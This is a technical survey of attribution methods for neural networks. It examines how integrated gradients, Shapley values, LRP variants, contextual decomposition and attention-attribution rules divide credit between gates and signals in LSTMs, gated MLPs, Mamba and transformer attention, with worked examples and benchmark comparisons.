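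A further axiom, affine scale invariance, closes this gap for products. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes it as requiring that credit stay the same when someone changes a variable's unit or zero point, for instance from Celsius to Fahrenheit. We can then rescale both factors so that each runs from 0 to 1. The interaction term becomes ΔgΔs·uv, where u and v are interchangeable and have equal values, so symmetry gives each of them half. This argument doesn't involve a path, and I think it is the best axiomatic case for the even split.

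*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the case for the straight-line path in integrated gradients is stronger because several sets of axioms lead to it, but that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

### Powers make the split unequal

Path methods stop agreeing with the Shapley value when a variable appears more than once in a product. Take f = g²s with a baseline of zero. At fraction α of the path, the gradient is 2gs·α² for the gate and g²·α² for the signal. The integral of α² is 1/3, so the gate gets 2/3 of the output and the signal gets 1/3. With g = 0.9 and s = 5, the output is 4.05, and the gate gets 2.70 and the signal 1.35. The Shapley value gives each 2.025.

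The same calculation gives the shares mentioned earlier, which are proportional to the exponents, including 100/101 for x₁ and 1/101 for x₂ in x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer the unequal split because an even split ignores what we know about how the function works. Percentage changes also support an unequal split, since raising x₁ by 1% multiplies the output by about 2.7, while raising x₂ by 1% multiplies it by only 1.01. Still, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists and recommend choosing one to suit the application.

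The disagreement shrinks quickly as the input and baseline get closer. Feng and colleagues give formulas for both methods' credits for this kind of function with any baseline. Subtracting them shows that the Shapley value gives the signal Δs(Δg)²/6 more than integrated gradients does. In the running example, the signal gets 1.70 under the Shapley value and 1.37 under integrated gradients, out of a total change of 4.01. If the baseline is instead a gate of 0.8 and a signal of 4.5, the difference is less than 0.001.

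The methods can also disagree on functions without powers. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. The straight-line path gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is always the smaller input along it, while the Shapley value gives each input half. They call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective". Feng and colleagues fitted small networks to simulated data with several kinds of interaction and found that the differences between the methods were not excessively large. Their functions had only five to eight inputs, so this is weak evidence about language models.

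### The exponent depends on the scale

The main objection to the unequal split is that exponents depend on how we measure a quantity. If we define u = g², the function g²s becomes u·s, and integrated gradients gives u and s half each. The computation is the same, and u carries the same information as a positive g. Affine scale invariance does not prevent this, because it covers only changes of unit and zero point, not squaring.

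The split again depends on the path. When g moves in a straight line from zero, u covers only a fraction t² of its change by time t. The formula a/(a + b) with a = 2 and b = 1 then gives the gate 2/3 of the credit. The Shapley value is unaffected because it uses only the endpoints, which are the same on either scale.

In a SwiGLU layer, the choice of scale can change the sign of the credit. The gate is Swish(z) = z·σ(z), where z is a projection of the layer's input and σ squashes z into a number between 0 and 1. An analyst can treat either z or Swish(z) as the component. Suppose z = −3 and the signal s = 5, with baselines of zero, so the output is −0.711. If the component is Swish(z), integrated gradients gives it half of the output. If the component is z, the signal gets −1.046 and z gets +0.335. Swish falls to about −0.28 on the way to z = −3 before it climbs back to −0.14, so the average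 gate along the path is more negative than the final one. The effect is milder at z = 2, where z gets 56% of the credit.

Some inputs, such as a temperature or a pixel's brightness, arguably have a natural scale. That is much harder to argue for a neuron, because the network computes both z and Swish(z). An analyst who uses integrated gradients on internal components should therefore be able to justify the chosen scale.

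### Integrated Hessians

Joseph Janizek, Pascal Sturmfels and Su-In Lee extended integrated gradients to pairs in 2021. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients twice. It first computes the signal's credit, then treats that credit as a function of the inputs and asks how much of it comes from the gate. The pair's credit is this amount plus the amount from the reverse order:

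IH_gs = 2ΔgΔs ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²F/∂g∂s (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

For a product, the second derivative is 1 and the double integral of αβ is 1/4, so the pair gets half of the interaction term and each single factor gets a quarter. In the running example, the gate gets 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, the signal gets 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 and the pair gets 1.4. The interaction term is 2.8, so a reader who takes the pair's credit as the size of the interaction would underestimate it by half.

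Lundstrom and Razaviyayn regard this as a flaw because a pure interaction between two variables should not show up as an effect of either one alone. Their corrected version gives each single variable and each pair its own term directly, and applies Integrated Hessians only to the terms that involve three or more variables. The pair then gets the full 2.8.

With a zero baseline, the original method divides g²s into 4/9 for the gate alone, 1/9 for the signal alone and 4/9 for the pair. Splitting the pair's credit equally gives the gate 2/3 and the signal 1/3, the same as integrated gradients, so the pairwise version also depends on the scale.

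### Three versions for internal components

Sundararajan and colleagues defined integrated gradients for a network's inputs. Researchers have since adapted the method to internal components in several ways. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three.

Conductance moves the network's input along a straight line, and the internal components change with it. At each step, it multiplies the gradient with respect to a component by how much that component changed. Lundstrom and colleagues use the chain rule to show that the credits in a layer add up to the full change in output if the whole computation passes through that layer.

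The second version, IG-inputs, moves the input the same way but averages the gradient over the path, then multiplies it by the component's total change. Arora and colleagues call this path integral misspecified. IG-inputs approximates conductance well if the component changes at a fairly steady rate along the path, but in general it doesn't conserve credit.

IG-activations moves a component from its baseline value to its actual value while the model runs on the actual input, so everything that doesn't depend on the component keeps its actual value. The result for one component equals the change in output from resetting that component alone to its baseline. Scoring both factors of a product this way counts the interaction term twice, as gradient times input does.

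To compare the three, suppose that when the input has moved a fraction α of the way, the signal has completed α of its change from 1 to 5 and the gate has completed α³ of its change from 0.2 to 0.9. Over the full path, the output changes by 4.3.

| Method | What moves | Gate | Signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | The input, with all components following | 2.8 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| IG-inputs | The input, with all components following | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
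| IG-activations | One component at a time | 3.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

The gate ranks first under conductance and IG-inputs, and the signal ranks first under IG-activations. All three methods are called integrated gradients, so when a paper reports using "integrated gradients" on neurons, readers can't tell from the name how the method divides credit for a product.

Under conductance, the earlier layers determine λ, because they determine which factor lags behind. In a bilinear layer whose input moves in a straight line, both factors also move in straight lines and the split is even. A Swish function or a nonlinear earlier layer bends the path, which can make the split uneven. The resulting division comes from the model's own computation, which could be a reason to prefer it, but the path runs through inputs that lie between two texts, and a point halfway between the vectors for two words usually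 isn't the vector for any word.

Arora and colleagues consider conductance arguably the most principled version, but note that recent benchmarks don't use it. They list scores for the other two versions, IG-inputs and IG-activations, on a benchmark that selects parts of Llama 3.1 by attribution and measures how far the selected parts' behaviour departs from the full model's. Lower scores are better, and random selection scores 0.74. Over five tasks, IG-inputs averages 0.10 and IG-activations 0.16, and two sets of science questions account for nearly all of the difference. A method that uses one gradient and no path averages 0.08, so integrating along a path did not help on average on this benchmark.

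Conserving credit at every stage doesn't guarantee a consistent answer either. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applied integrated gradients separately to the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in BERT, an older language model. It then combined the two sets of shares and compared the result with integrated gradients on the whole layer. Both calculations conserve credit, but how closely they agreed depended mainly on the baseline for attention. The best attention baseline replaced every token's vector with that of the token whose output was being explained. This baseline makes a token's credit for its own output zero by construction, so *LIG* had to estimate that credit another way.

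### What conserving methods cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on every method with two properties, however it splits the interaction term. The first property is conservation. The second, which they call linearity, is weaker than the usual axiom of that name. It requires only that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the credit that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients, the Shapley value and any average over paths have both properties.

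The theorem concerns questions about the model's behaviour near the actual input, such as whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly. It makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

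Under these assumptions, no test based on the feature's attribution can do better than random guessing in the worst case. If the test correctly identifies rising models with probability p, it correctly identifies falling models with probability at most 1 − p.

A model with one feature shows why. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, f(x) = x and f(x) = 4x − 3x² both go from 0 to 1, so conservation requires a credit of 1 for each. But at x = 1 the first function is rising while the second is falling. The proof generalises this by building models that behave as required near the input and vary elsewhere to produce any desired attribution.

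Despite the theorem, attributions do identify the behaviour of linear models, and the plain gradient, which doesn't conserve credit, reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes. Running the model many times also works if its output cannot change too steeply. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5% change in ten pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The theorem also doesn't apply when the range in question includes the whole baseline, so it doesn't rule out using attributions to ask what would happen if a component returned to its baseline value.

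To test whether trained networks behave better than the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They used attribution methods to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The networks were small, and the features were inputs, not neurons or attention heads. The worst-case argument should also apply to internal components wherever the rest of the network is flexible enough, but the experiments do not test that.

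## Should a gate receive any credit?

For a plain product, the Shapley value and integrated gradients treat the gate and the signal the same way. Many researchers who explained LSTMs argued instead that a gate should get no credit, because it controls the flow of information without being information itself. Researchers who explain newer models often give the gate half the credit. Each group tested its rule against the other's and found its own clearly better. Both results can be right, because the gates in an LSTM and a gated MLP get their values from different places.

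### Passing credit backward through a product

Both rules belong to LRP, which calls credit "relevance" and passes the output score backward one layer at a time. A neuron j in a linear layer adds up terms x_i·w_ij to get z_j, so each input receives credit in proportion to its term:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i·w_ij / z_j) R_j.

If a neuron has a credit of 5 and its two inputs contributed 8 and −3, the inputs get 8 and −3. An activation function has one input and one output, so credit passes through it unchanged. The process ends at the input tokens and takes about as much compute as a gradient.

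Conservation is only approximate in practice because intercepts and stabilisers absorb some of the credit (*Playing the network backward*, 2026). Intercepts are constants that layers add, and stabilisers are small terms that most implementations add to z_j to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. LRP can also violate the dummy axiom because, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, some of its rules give credit to an input that never affects the output.

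The formula for linear layers applies only to sums, so a product needs its own rule. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compared the signal-take-all and half rules with two versions of the proportional rule. One version divides a credit of R between the gate and the signal in proportion to z_g and z_s, the inputs to their activation functions. The other, the absolute proportional rule, uses the absolute values of z_g and z_s.

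The proportional rule is unstable when the two inputs have opposite signs. If z_g = 1 and z_s = −0.9, they sum to 0.1, so the gate gets 10R and the signal gets −9R. Splitting R in proportion to their absolute values would give them 0.53R and 0.47R. The companion chapter by Arras and colleagues, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, reports that the proportional rule needed a stabiliser of 0.2 to be usable on a sentiment task, while 0.001 was enough for the other rules.

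### What the LSTM experiments tested

To get a task with a known correct attribution, Arras and colleagues generated sequences in which every entry has two slots. Two entries hold a number in the first slot, and all the others hold a number in the second. The network has to add the two numbers in the first slot or, in a second task, subtract the later one from the earlier one. An LSTM with a single memory cell and 17 trainable parameters can do this. Arras and colleagues trained 50 such networks for each task on sequences of up to 10 entries and computed attributions on 2,500 test sequences of 13 or 14 entries. For subtraction, the credit given to the first number should have a 100% correlation with that number, and the credit given to the second should have a −100% correlation with the second number.

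They also used a larger LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes. They removed up to three words from each sentence, starting with the word with the most credit, and measured how much the accuracy fell. On their scale, 0 is the effect of removing random words, and 100 is the effect of removing the words whose individual deletion most lowers the probability of the correct class.

| Rule | Subtraction, first number | Subtraction, second number | Word removal |
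|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 98.5% | −99.3% | 97 |
| Half | 7.7% | −28.9% | −3 |
| Proportional | 3.1% | −8.4% | 15 |
| Absolute proportional | 1.2% | −23.0% | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 97.9% | −98.8% | 66 |

The half rule did no better than chance at finding important words, probably because an LSTM multiplies its memory by a forget gate at every step. The rule gives half of the memory's credit to the gate each time. A number that entered the memory n steps before the end passes through n forget gates, one input gate and one output gate, so it keeps (1/2)ⁿ⁺² of its credit along this route. That is 1/4 for a number that entered at the last step and 1/64 for one that entered four steps earlier.

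The results fit this explanation. In both tasks, the half rule did better on the later number than on the earlier one. On addition, the mean squared difference between the two numbers' combined credit and the output was 1.1, compared with about 1.17 if neither number had received any credit.

Signal-take-all avoids this loss. Arras and colleagues show that under this rule, credit for old content shrinks only by the product of the forget gates, the same factor by which the content has shrunk in memory.

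However, the failure of the half rule is weak evidence against splitting the interaction term. Suppose a forget gate stays at 0.9 whatever the input is. The gate has not changed from its baseline, so the interaction term is zero and the whole change in the product comes from the signal. The Shapley value, which splits only the interaction term, would therefore give the signal all the credit. The half rule fails because it halves the entire product, including the part that comes from the signal alone.

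Many gates in the small networks probably behaved like this, at least locally. Gradient times input counts interaction terms twice, yet it did almost as well as signal-take-all on both tasks, and its credits nearly added up to the output. So small changes in the input must have barely changed the gates' values.

The design of the arithmetic task also assumes part of the answer. The standard version includes markers for the numbers to be added, but Arras and colleagues removed them because it is unclear how much credit a marker should get. A marker would naturally act through a gate, by letting the marked number into memory, so removing the markers excluded the inputs whose credit depends most on the rule. The expected answer for subtraction also gives no credit for the order of the numbers, although the network needs the order to get the sign right. Arras and colleagues describe the task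 as a necessary but not sufficient test.

The word-removal test is less circular because it compares attributions with the effects of deleting words. A word that modifies other words can still earn credit under signal-take-all. In 213 two-word phrases where a negation reversed a positive word, the negation received an average credit of 2.5 towards the negative class, and the positive word received −1.4. The negation can earn credit because it feeds the signals as well as the gates.

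A word that acts mainly through gates would still be hard to detect. The classifier got the sentence "it never fails to engage us" wrong, and Arras and colleagues took the attributions as a sign that it had ignored "never". The wrong prediction supports that reading, but the attributions would look much the same if "never" had affected only the gates.

### A justification that depends on the activation functions

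Arras and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for signal-take-all. They approximate the credit that arrives at the product as

R(z_g, z_s) = c · sigmoid(z_g) · tanh(z_s),

where c is a constant. They then look for the nearest point where this function is zero and use a first-order Taylor expansion around that point to divide the credit. A sigmoid is never zero, so the function can reach zero only if z_s = 0. The nearest such point keeps z_g at its actual value. Going from there to the actual input changes only the signal, so the gate's first-order term is zero and the signal gets all the credit. If the signal has no tanh, the first-order term equals the full product. With tanh, it is too large when z_s is large.

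The argument amounts to choosing a baseline where the signal is zero and the gate already has its actual value, so there is no interaction term to divide. A baseline where the gate is closed or has its average value would lead to a different conclusion.

The argument doesn't apply to every gate, and Arras and colleagues say that using sigmoids for both factors would suggest another rule. In a bilinear layer, either factor can be zero, and the smallest change that makes the product zero is to set the smaller factor to zero. If the gate is 0.9 and the signal is 5, the gate is smaller, so by the same argument the gate gets credit for the whole 4.5 and the signal gets none. The gate in a SwiGLU layer can also reach zero, so the argument doesn't support signal-take-all for most current language models.

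Sigmoid gates and the signal-take-all rule are both still in use. In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to a network that identifies flooded areas in drone images. The network combines its branches by multiplying one of them by a sigmoid of another. They argue that the gate only modulates the signal, so the credit arriving at the product already reflects the gate's effect. But that credit reflects the signal's effect just as much, so this doesn't justify giving the signal all of it. Their quantitative test of this network doesn't support the rule either, because it covers only the last four convolutional layers, and credit reaches those layers before it passes through any of these gates.

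Lu, Odry and colleagues (2023), in *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis*, reject signal-take-all for a similar kind of gate. Their network uses three types of brain scan to predict whether a patient has severe disability. To compute the weight for each type of scan, it multiplies a tanh signal s by a sigmoid gate g. They argue that both factors contribute to this weight, so they divide the credit in proportion to |s| and |g|. They measure both values after the activation functions, which limit their range.

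The choice of rule changed which brain regions stood out. Their rule highlighted the left caudate and the right internal capsule, but signal-take-all did not. They then averaged the tissue measurements over the 40% of locations with the most credit and compared these averages with the patients' disability scores. For a measure of nerve-fibre density, the correlation was 0.44 under their rule and 0.35 under signal-take-all. For another tissue measure, the correlations were −0.37 and −0.28, respectively.

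This is modest evidence for the paper's rule. The study included 166 patients and reports no test of whether the difference between the rules is significant. The correlations also have the wrong sign, since tissue damage should lower fibre density. One possible reason is that the highlighted locations differ from patient to patient.

### Why gated MLPs need a correction

In a gated MLP, the gate and the signal are both functions of the same input vector, and both grow with it. Arora and colleagues use this to prove that gradient times input doubles the credit at every such layer. They first treat the sigmoid inside Swish as a constant c. One neuron then computes

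h(x) = c · (w·x) · (v·x),

where w and v are the weights of the two projections. Doubling x multiplies h by four, and in general h(αx) = α²h(x). Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree two. Differentiating both sides with respect to α and then setting α = 1 gives

Σ_i x_i · ∂h/∂x_i = 2h(x).

The left side is the total credit under gradient times input, which is twice the neuron's value. The half rule restores conservation by halving the gradient at the product.

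The proof relies on freezing the sigmoid. This is itself a signal-take-all decision, because it gives the sigmoid no credit. Without freezing, the factor would be 2 + z(1 − sigmoid(z)) instead of 2, where z = w·x. It would be 2.24 at z = 2 and −0.86 at z = −3, where the total credit would have the wrong sign. The method therefore gives the sigmoid no credit and half to each of the other two terms multiplied in a SwiGLU neuron.

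Doubling can change which component ranks first. Suppose the output is F = a + b², where component a reaches the output directly and component b feeds both factors of a gated neuron. With a = 1.5 and b = 1, the direct path contributes 1.5 and the gated path contributes 1, and the half rule assigns these values as credit. Gradient times input assigns 1.5 to a and 2 to b, so it ranks b first. Setting each component to zero lowers the output by 1.5 and 1, which matches the half rule. The error grows with depth. A path that contributes 0.05 and passes through five gated layers would get a credit of 1.6 and also outrank a.

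The doubling is an error only if the same component feeds both factors. If one component supplies the gate and another supplies the signal, gradient times input gives each a credit of 1, and removing either one lowers the output by 1. The half rule gives each 0.5, so a direct path worth 0.8 would rank above both, although removing it would lower the output by only 0.8.

The half rule can also mislead when the baseline is another prompt. For pairs of prompts, Arora and colleagues multiply the halved gradient by the change in a component from one prompt to the other. Suppose a and b are 1.35 and 0.9 on the second prompt. Component a accounts for 0.15 of the difference in output and b for 0.19. The plain gradient gives 0.15 and 0.20, which is nearly right, but the halved gradient gives 0.15 and 0.10, which wrongly ranks a above b. The proof of conservation covers a baseline of zero, and the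 half rule reduces credit too much when the two prompts are close together. RelP, which uses this rule, still does well on benchmarks with paired prompts, so other sources of error may matter more in practice.

*MambaLIFT* (2026) avoids this problem by stating conservation in terms of changes from a reference input. At every operation, the credits for the changes in the inputs must add up to the credit for the change in the output. For a product, this rules out both doubling and excessive halving, but it allows any fraction λ of the interaction term to go to one factor, with the rest going to the other.

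### Where the half rule and signal-take-all disagree

If one component supplies the entire input of a gated neuron, the half rule and signal-take-all give it the same credit, because the gate's half and the signal's half both go back to that component. The two rules differ when two features of the input affect the gate and the signal to different degrees.

Suppose a bilinear neuron has a gate of 4, with 3 coming from feature A and 1 from feature B. Its signal is 5, with 2 from A and 3 from B. The output of 20 is then the sum of four products:

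- 6 from A in both factors (3 × 2)
- 9 from A in the gate and B in the signal (3 × 3)
- 2 from B in the gate and A in the signal (1 × 2)
- 3 from B in both factors (1 × 3)

| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Half | 11.5 | 8.5 | 20 |
| Gradient times input | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Drop in output when the feature is removed | 17 | 14 | 31 |

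Signal-take-all ranks B first because B supplies more of the signal. The other three methods rank A first. Within a single neuron, the half rule always gives the same order as gradient times input, because it only halves the credits. The two orders can differ only when the paths being compared have different numbers of gates.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested this choice on the gate that scales the output of the sequence-processing part of each Mamba block. Either halving the credit or freezing the gate restores conservation there. They preferred the half rule because it stays closer to the direction of the gradient. They masked parts of the input in order of credit and scored how well the order matched the effect on the model's output. The half rule scored 1.98 on film reviews, against 1.58 for the frozen gate, and 4.72 on images, against 3.59. This is more direct evidence for the half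 rule than RelP's benchmark results, because only the treatment of the gate changed. However, the test favours methods that rank inputs by the effect of removing them, as the half rule does in the example with A and B.

They did not test freezing the sequence-processing part and crediting only the gate. That part carries information over long distances, and they expected freezing it to lose information the model uses.

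The same method applies signal-take-all elsewhere in the block. The sequence-processing part updates its state by

h_t = A_t·h_{t−1} + B_t·x_t,

where A_t and B_t depend on the input. A_t does the same job as an LSTM's forget gate, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues freeze it along with B_t. Credit for an early token therefore doesn't lose half its value at every later step. They apply the half rule only to the gate that acts once per block, where both factors come from the block's input and both halves return to it. This explains how the half rule could fail in LSTMs and succeed in Mamba.

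*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes versions of LRP that also split credit evenly between the two factors of products inside attention. These factors can come from different tokens, so the two halves of the credit may go to different tokens.

### Sorting interactions instead of splitting them

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) uses contextual decomposition to estimate how much of an LSTM's output comes from a chosen phrase alone. The method divides every internal state into a part β, which comes only from the phrase, and a part γ, which involves anything else. To split a product, it writes the gate and the signal as sums of contributions from the phrase, the context and the intercepts. Because sigmoid and tanh are not additive, it calculates each contribution by averaging over the orders in which the terms could enter, as the Shapley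 value does. It then multiplies out the two sums and sorts the resulting terms into β and γ.

A term stays in β if it combines the phrase with itself or with an intercept, and goes to γ if it combines the phrase with its context. In the example above, A would get 6, B would get 3, and the remaining 11 would belong to neither. Murdoch and colleagues do not decompose the output gate, however, because doing so did not improve their results. They multiply β by the whole gate, which is signal-take-all.

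Keeping interactions out of a phrase's score can make the score easier to interpret. In the negative phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition gives "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. The four methods compared with it give "favorite" a neutral or negative score, because their scores mix the word with its context. On film reviews, contextual decomposition's scores for single words had a correlation of 0.76 with the coefficients of a simple linear model, against 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. Arras and colleagues object that this linear model ignores word order, so agreement with it is not a good test of word scores for an LSTM.

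In their own experiments, contextual decomposition scored 92 on word removal and was almost perfect on addition, but it failed on subtraction, with correlations of −25.9% and −50.0%. They suspect that saturated gates make the additive approximation inaccurate. The sorting rule may also contribute, because the network should add or subtract a number depending on whether another number came before it, and γ absorbs all such interactions.

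Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, showed that sorting the terms differently can support a different account of what a model has learned. They studied how an LSTM language model chooses between singular and plural verbs in sentences such as "The boys near the car greet". Expanding the forget and input gates gives 15 terms, of which the original method assigns five to the phrase. They argued that this discards too much, because the subject determines the form of the verb but the words in between determine when the model should use that information. They therefore also credited the phrase with terms in which it supplies the signal and the context supplies the gate, but not the reverse. For A and B, this would change the credits from 6 and 3 to 8 and 12, the same as under signal-take-all, putting B ahead of A.

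They then varied what gets the credit for interactions with the intercepts. For each choice, they kept only the part of the model's output credited to the subject and checked how often it still favoured the correct verb.

| What remains of the output | Singular subject, plural noun in between | Plural subject, singular noun in between |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87.2% | 92.0% |
| Subject, with intercept interactions | 90.3% | 100% |
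| Subject, without intercept interactions | 60.5% | 100% |
| Intercepts, without the words' own contributions | 98.8% | 0% |

The model seems to get the verb's number from the subject for both singulars and plurals if interactions with intercepts are credited to the subject, but only for plurals if they are not. Jumelet and colleagues concluded that singular is the model's default, stored partly in its intercepts, and that the model needs evidence from the subject to predict a plural verb. Frequency doesn't explain this default, because the plural verbs in the test appeared more than five times as often in the training text as the singular ones.

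The size of the effect also depends on whether the final layer's own intercepts are included and on the order of the terms. Those intercepts favour plural verbs. Without them, removing the intercept interactions lowers the subject's accuracy on singular sentences only from 99.3% to 83.5%. Murdoch and colleagues always let the intercept enter first, while Jumelet and colleagues averaged over all orders. Jumelet and colleagues realised how much the order mattered only after reviewers had read their paper, and the correction changed their numbers but not their conclusions.

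The model showed a similar default for gender. When both people in a sentence had stereotypically female jobs, the model still ranked "he" above "she" in 84.6% of cases, and the intercepts alone ranked "he" higher in all of them. Whether someone trying to remove this preference should look in the representations of the job titles or in the intercepts depends partly on which of them gets the credit for their interaction.

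## Does the credit in attention belong to the pattern or to the content it carries?

An attention head also multiplies a gate by a signal, since its attention pattern scales the content at each position. As with any other gate, an analyst can give the content all the credit or split the credit between the pattern and the content. But the weights in a pattern sum to one, so one can rise only if others fall, and each weight depends on two positions in the text. The choice of convention therefore has effects in attention that do not appear with a single gate and signal.

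### Two products and a competition

With query q_i, keys k_j and contents v_j (usually called values), a head computes

score: z_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

weight: A_ij = exp(z_ij) / Σ_m exp(z_im)

output: o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax stands between the two products, and it lowers every other weight whenever one score rises. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the weights unchanged.

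Suppose a head reads from two positions. The content at the first would add 5 to the score of some answer if the head read only from there, and the content at the second would add 1. The first position's attention score is higher by 2.2, which gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and an output of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The first position's content contributes 4.5 of this, and the second's contributes 0.1. Deleting the second position raises the output to 5 even though its content contributes positively, because softmax transfers its weight to the first.

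### What frozen attention leaves out

The simplest convention treats the pattern as a constant. *XAI for Transformers* proposed this to restore conservation, the property that credits sum to the output, which gradient times input breaks. When the scores and contents are centred, the credits from gradient times input exceed the output by twice the covariance between scores and contents, computed with the attention weights as probabilities. The covariance is counted once through the query and once through the key. In the example it is 0.79, so gradient times input assigns a total credit of 6.2 for an output of 4.6. The excess is negative when the highest-scoring positions carry content that lowers the output.

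Freezing the pattern removes the excess. In code, one instruction stops the gradient from passing through the pattern, and ordinary gradient times input then gives the credits. The content at position j gets A_ij v_j, and queries and keys get no credit. This is the signal-take-all rule, and *XAI for Transformers* cites its success in LSTMs as support.

Freezing attention also lets researchers who map circuits avoid the disputed question of how to divide credit for a product. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build attribution graphs, which show how features inside a language model influence each other and the output on a particular prompt. They first train a substitute for the MLP layers, made of features that are easier to interpret than neurons. For each prompt, they add corrections so that the substitute reproduces the model's activations exactly, and they freeze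 the attention patterns and normalisation scales. Each feature's input is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges, where an edge is the source feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and dividing credit for a sum is uncontroversial.

The cost appears when two prompts lead a head to attend to different places. Write A_j⁰ and v_j⁰ for the weights and contents on one prompt, A_j and v_j for those on the other, and Δ for the change. The output changes by

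Σ_j v_j⁰ΔA_j + Σ_j A_j⁰Δv_j + Σ_j ΔA_jΔv_j.

If we freeze the pattern at its values on the second prompt, the content at position j gets credit A_jΔv_j, so the contents together get the last two terms. If the prompts differ only in the pattern, every Δv_j is zero, so every credit is zero too. In the example, reversing the weights to 0.1 and 0.9 gives an output of 1.4, and frozen attention assigns no credit for the difference of 3.2 between the two prompts.

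Explaining each prompt separately, with a baseline of zero, doesn't solve the problem, because the first position's content gets 0.5 credit on one prompt and 4.5 on the other, although it is identical on both. Someone comparing the two explanations could easily conclude that the content had changed.

Ameisen and colleagues describe this as a major limitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a direct edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't explain why the model attended to it. In another prompt, the model is given the "N" and has to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the graph shows hardly any influence from the word "National". They suspect the word acts mainly through attention patterns. They found many prompts on which this limitation makes the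 graphs "essentially useless".

### Sending credit back to queries and keys

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, apply the half rule to each product A_ij v_j, which they derive from the Shapley value with a baseline of zero. The weights' credit then has to pass through softmax to reach the scores, for which they use

R(z_j) = z_j · [R(A_j) − A_j · Σ_m R(A_m)],

where R is credit and the position i is left out. The credit for each score is finally split evenly between query and key.

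The softmax step doesn't conserve credit among the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that softmax gives each of N positions a weight of 1/N even when all scores are zero, so part of its output belongs to no input. They treat that part as an intercept, which absorbs credit. In the example, the contents and the weights each get 2.3, but only 0.4 of the weights' credit reaches the queries and keys, and the intercept absorbs the other 1.9. As a head concentrates on one position, the gradient of softmax shrinks towards zero, and so does the share of credit that reaches the queries and keys.

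A baseline of zero is questionable for the attention weights, because they always sum to one and can't all be zero. A uniform pattern seems a more natural reference. With a baseline of uniform weights and empty content, the contents' own term is 3 and the interaction term is 1.6, so splitting the interaction evenly gives the contents 3.8 and the pattern 0.8.

The softmax rule's credits also change when the same constant is added to every score, even though this has no effect on the head. If the scores are 2.2 and 0, the first gets a credit of 0.4 and the second gets 0. If both scores are 10 higher, the pattern is the same, but the credits are 2.2 and −1.8. The total is still 0.4, so only the split across positions changes, but that split determines which key, and ultimately which token, appears responsible.

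Achtibat and colleagues compared their method with frozen attention by replacing inputs from most to least important, then in the reverse order, and measuring the area between the two resulting curves. On Llama 2, their method scored 2.50 on film reviews and 10.93 on Wikipedia text, against 1.72 and 7.85 for frozen attention. On a question-answering test with Mixtral 8x7B, their method's top-ranked token was part of the correct answer 96% of the time, against 50% for frozen attention. They link the large gap on Mixtral to its expert layers and the nonlinear weighting in its feed-forward layers, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

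Their image classifier allows a better comparison because they ran both methods on it with the same noise-reducing rule for linear layers. The scores were 6.19 and 6.06. Without that rule, frozen attention scored only 2.53, so the rule for linear layers mattered far more than whether the pattern received credit.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* reaches the opposite conclusion with a different test, which masks one token at a time in BERT and correlates the change in output with the token's credit. On short film reviews, the correlation is 0.52 for frozen attention and 0.22 for AttnLRP, but on longer reviews the correlations are nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Freezing helps most in the middle and later layers. The paper's explanation is that a linear approximation of softmax works poorly when scores are large but similar, because removing one input can then change the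 pattern much more than the gradient predicts.

Even on the same model and data, the ranking of methods depends on the test. The paper also reports a test that removes tokens in order of credit, as Achtibat and colleagues did. On the short reviews, AttnLRP scored slightly higher than frozen attention (0.83 against 0.79), although its credit correlated less than half as strongly with the effects of deleting single tokens. On the longer reviews, frozen attention scored higher (6.75 against 6.36).

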